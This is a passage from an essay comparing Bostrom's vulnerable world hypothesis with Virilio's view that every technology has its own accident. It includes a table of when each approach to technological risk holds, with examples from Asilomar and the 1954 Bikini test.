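A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to produce. In his best-known example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a bomb with some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would now be 8,000 people, and it is hard to see how cities could have survived.

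Bostrom's claim neither implies Virilio's thesis nor follows from it, though it can sound like a grander version. Virilio held that every invention has some accident, which could be true even if every accident were as minor as a broken pair of spectacles. Bostrom claims that at least one possible invention would devastate civilisation by default. His claim allows for all the others to be harmless.

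Bostrom's catastrophes also have different causes. The homemade bomb does exactly what its maker wants. In another of his cases, many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and together they ruin the climate. Only one of his four kinds of vulnerability is an accident in the ordinary sense, in which a technology's hidden danger unintentionally destroys civilisation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, American physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not.

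The two claims therefore support different policies. If every invention has its own accident, each industry needs investigators, crash tests and perhaps a museum of its accidents. These wouldn't help much against a black ball, because a single one could destroy civilisation. Bostrom considers slowing down dangerous research, reducing the number of people who want to do harm, and strengthening policing and global government. His most extreme example is a world where everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities could stop anyone who began to make a weapon that destructive. He recognises that this could lead to tyranny, and he doesn't recommend it outright.

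Virilio would surely have called this the administration of fear. His thesis also supports a more useful objection, which is that a worldwide surveillance system is itself a technology, and its failure, or its capture by a tyrant, could harm everyone it watches. Bostrom could answer that tyranny might still be better than devastation. But this justifies the system only if the urn contains a black ball, and a long run of white and grey balls can't show whether it does.

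### When each answer is right

Each of these positions is right about some technologies, depending mainly on whether people can survive the first accident and learn from it.

| Position | Advice | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virilio | Study and exhibit accidents | People survive the first accident, or can simulate it well enough to find the cause | Nobody is left to study it |
| Jonas and Dupuy | Let the worst forecast decide | The first accident could be the last, and there is evidence of how it would happen | People could survive the accident and correct its cause, or forgoing the technology is as dangerous |
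| Advocates of restraint | Slow down or give up some technologies | The first accident would do great and lasting harm, and a safer substitute exists | Doing without the technology kills more people than using it |
| Wildavsky | Try things and correct the mistakes | The first accident is limited, visible and correctable | The first accident destroys the people who would have learned from it |
| Bostrom | Stop anyone from using certain inventions | A single use could bring devastation, so learning comes too late | No such invention exists, or the controls do more harm than it would |

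Virilio's museum of accidents suits his claim that every technology invents its own catastrophe much better than his claim about the integral accident. Most people are not on board when a ship sinks, so they can learn from the wreck in a museum, but an integral accident in the full sense might leave no one alive to learn from it. Virilio wanted a "laboratory of cataclysms" to help prevent such an accident, and simulations could serve that purpose. However, the Paris exhibition consisted mostly of disasters that had already happened.

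People can sometimes make the first accident small enough to learn from. The biologists at Asilomar did this when they agreed to carry out riskier experiments behind stronger barriers, including the use of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A company does it when it sends a new program to 1 percent of its customers first. Such limits make Wildavsky's advice reasonable for a technology that would otherwise be too dangerous to try. They don't help with a device that can only be tested at full strength.

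People also have to judge how bad the first accident could be before it happens, and experts can get this wrong. On 1 March 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons but got 15, because one form of the lithium in the bomb reacted when they had assumed it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout settled on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. In 1945 physicists had been right that an atomic bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, but if they had been wrong, nobody could have corrected the mistake.
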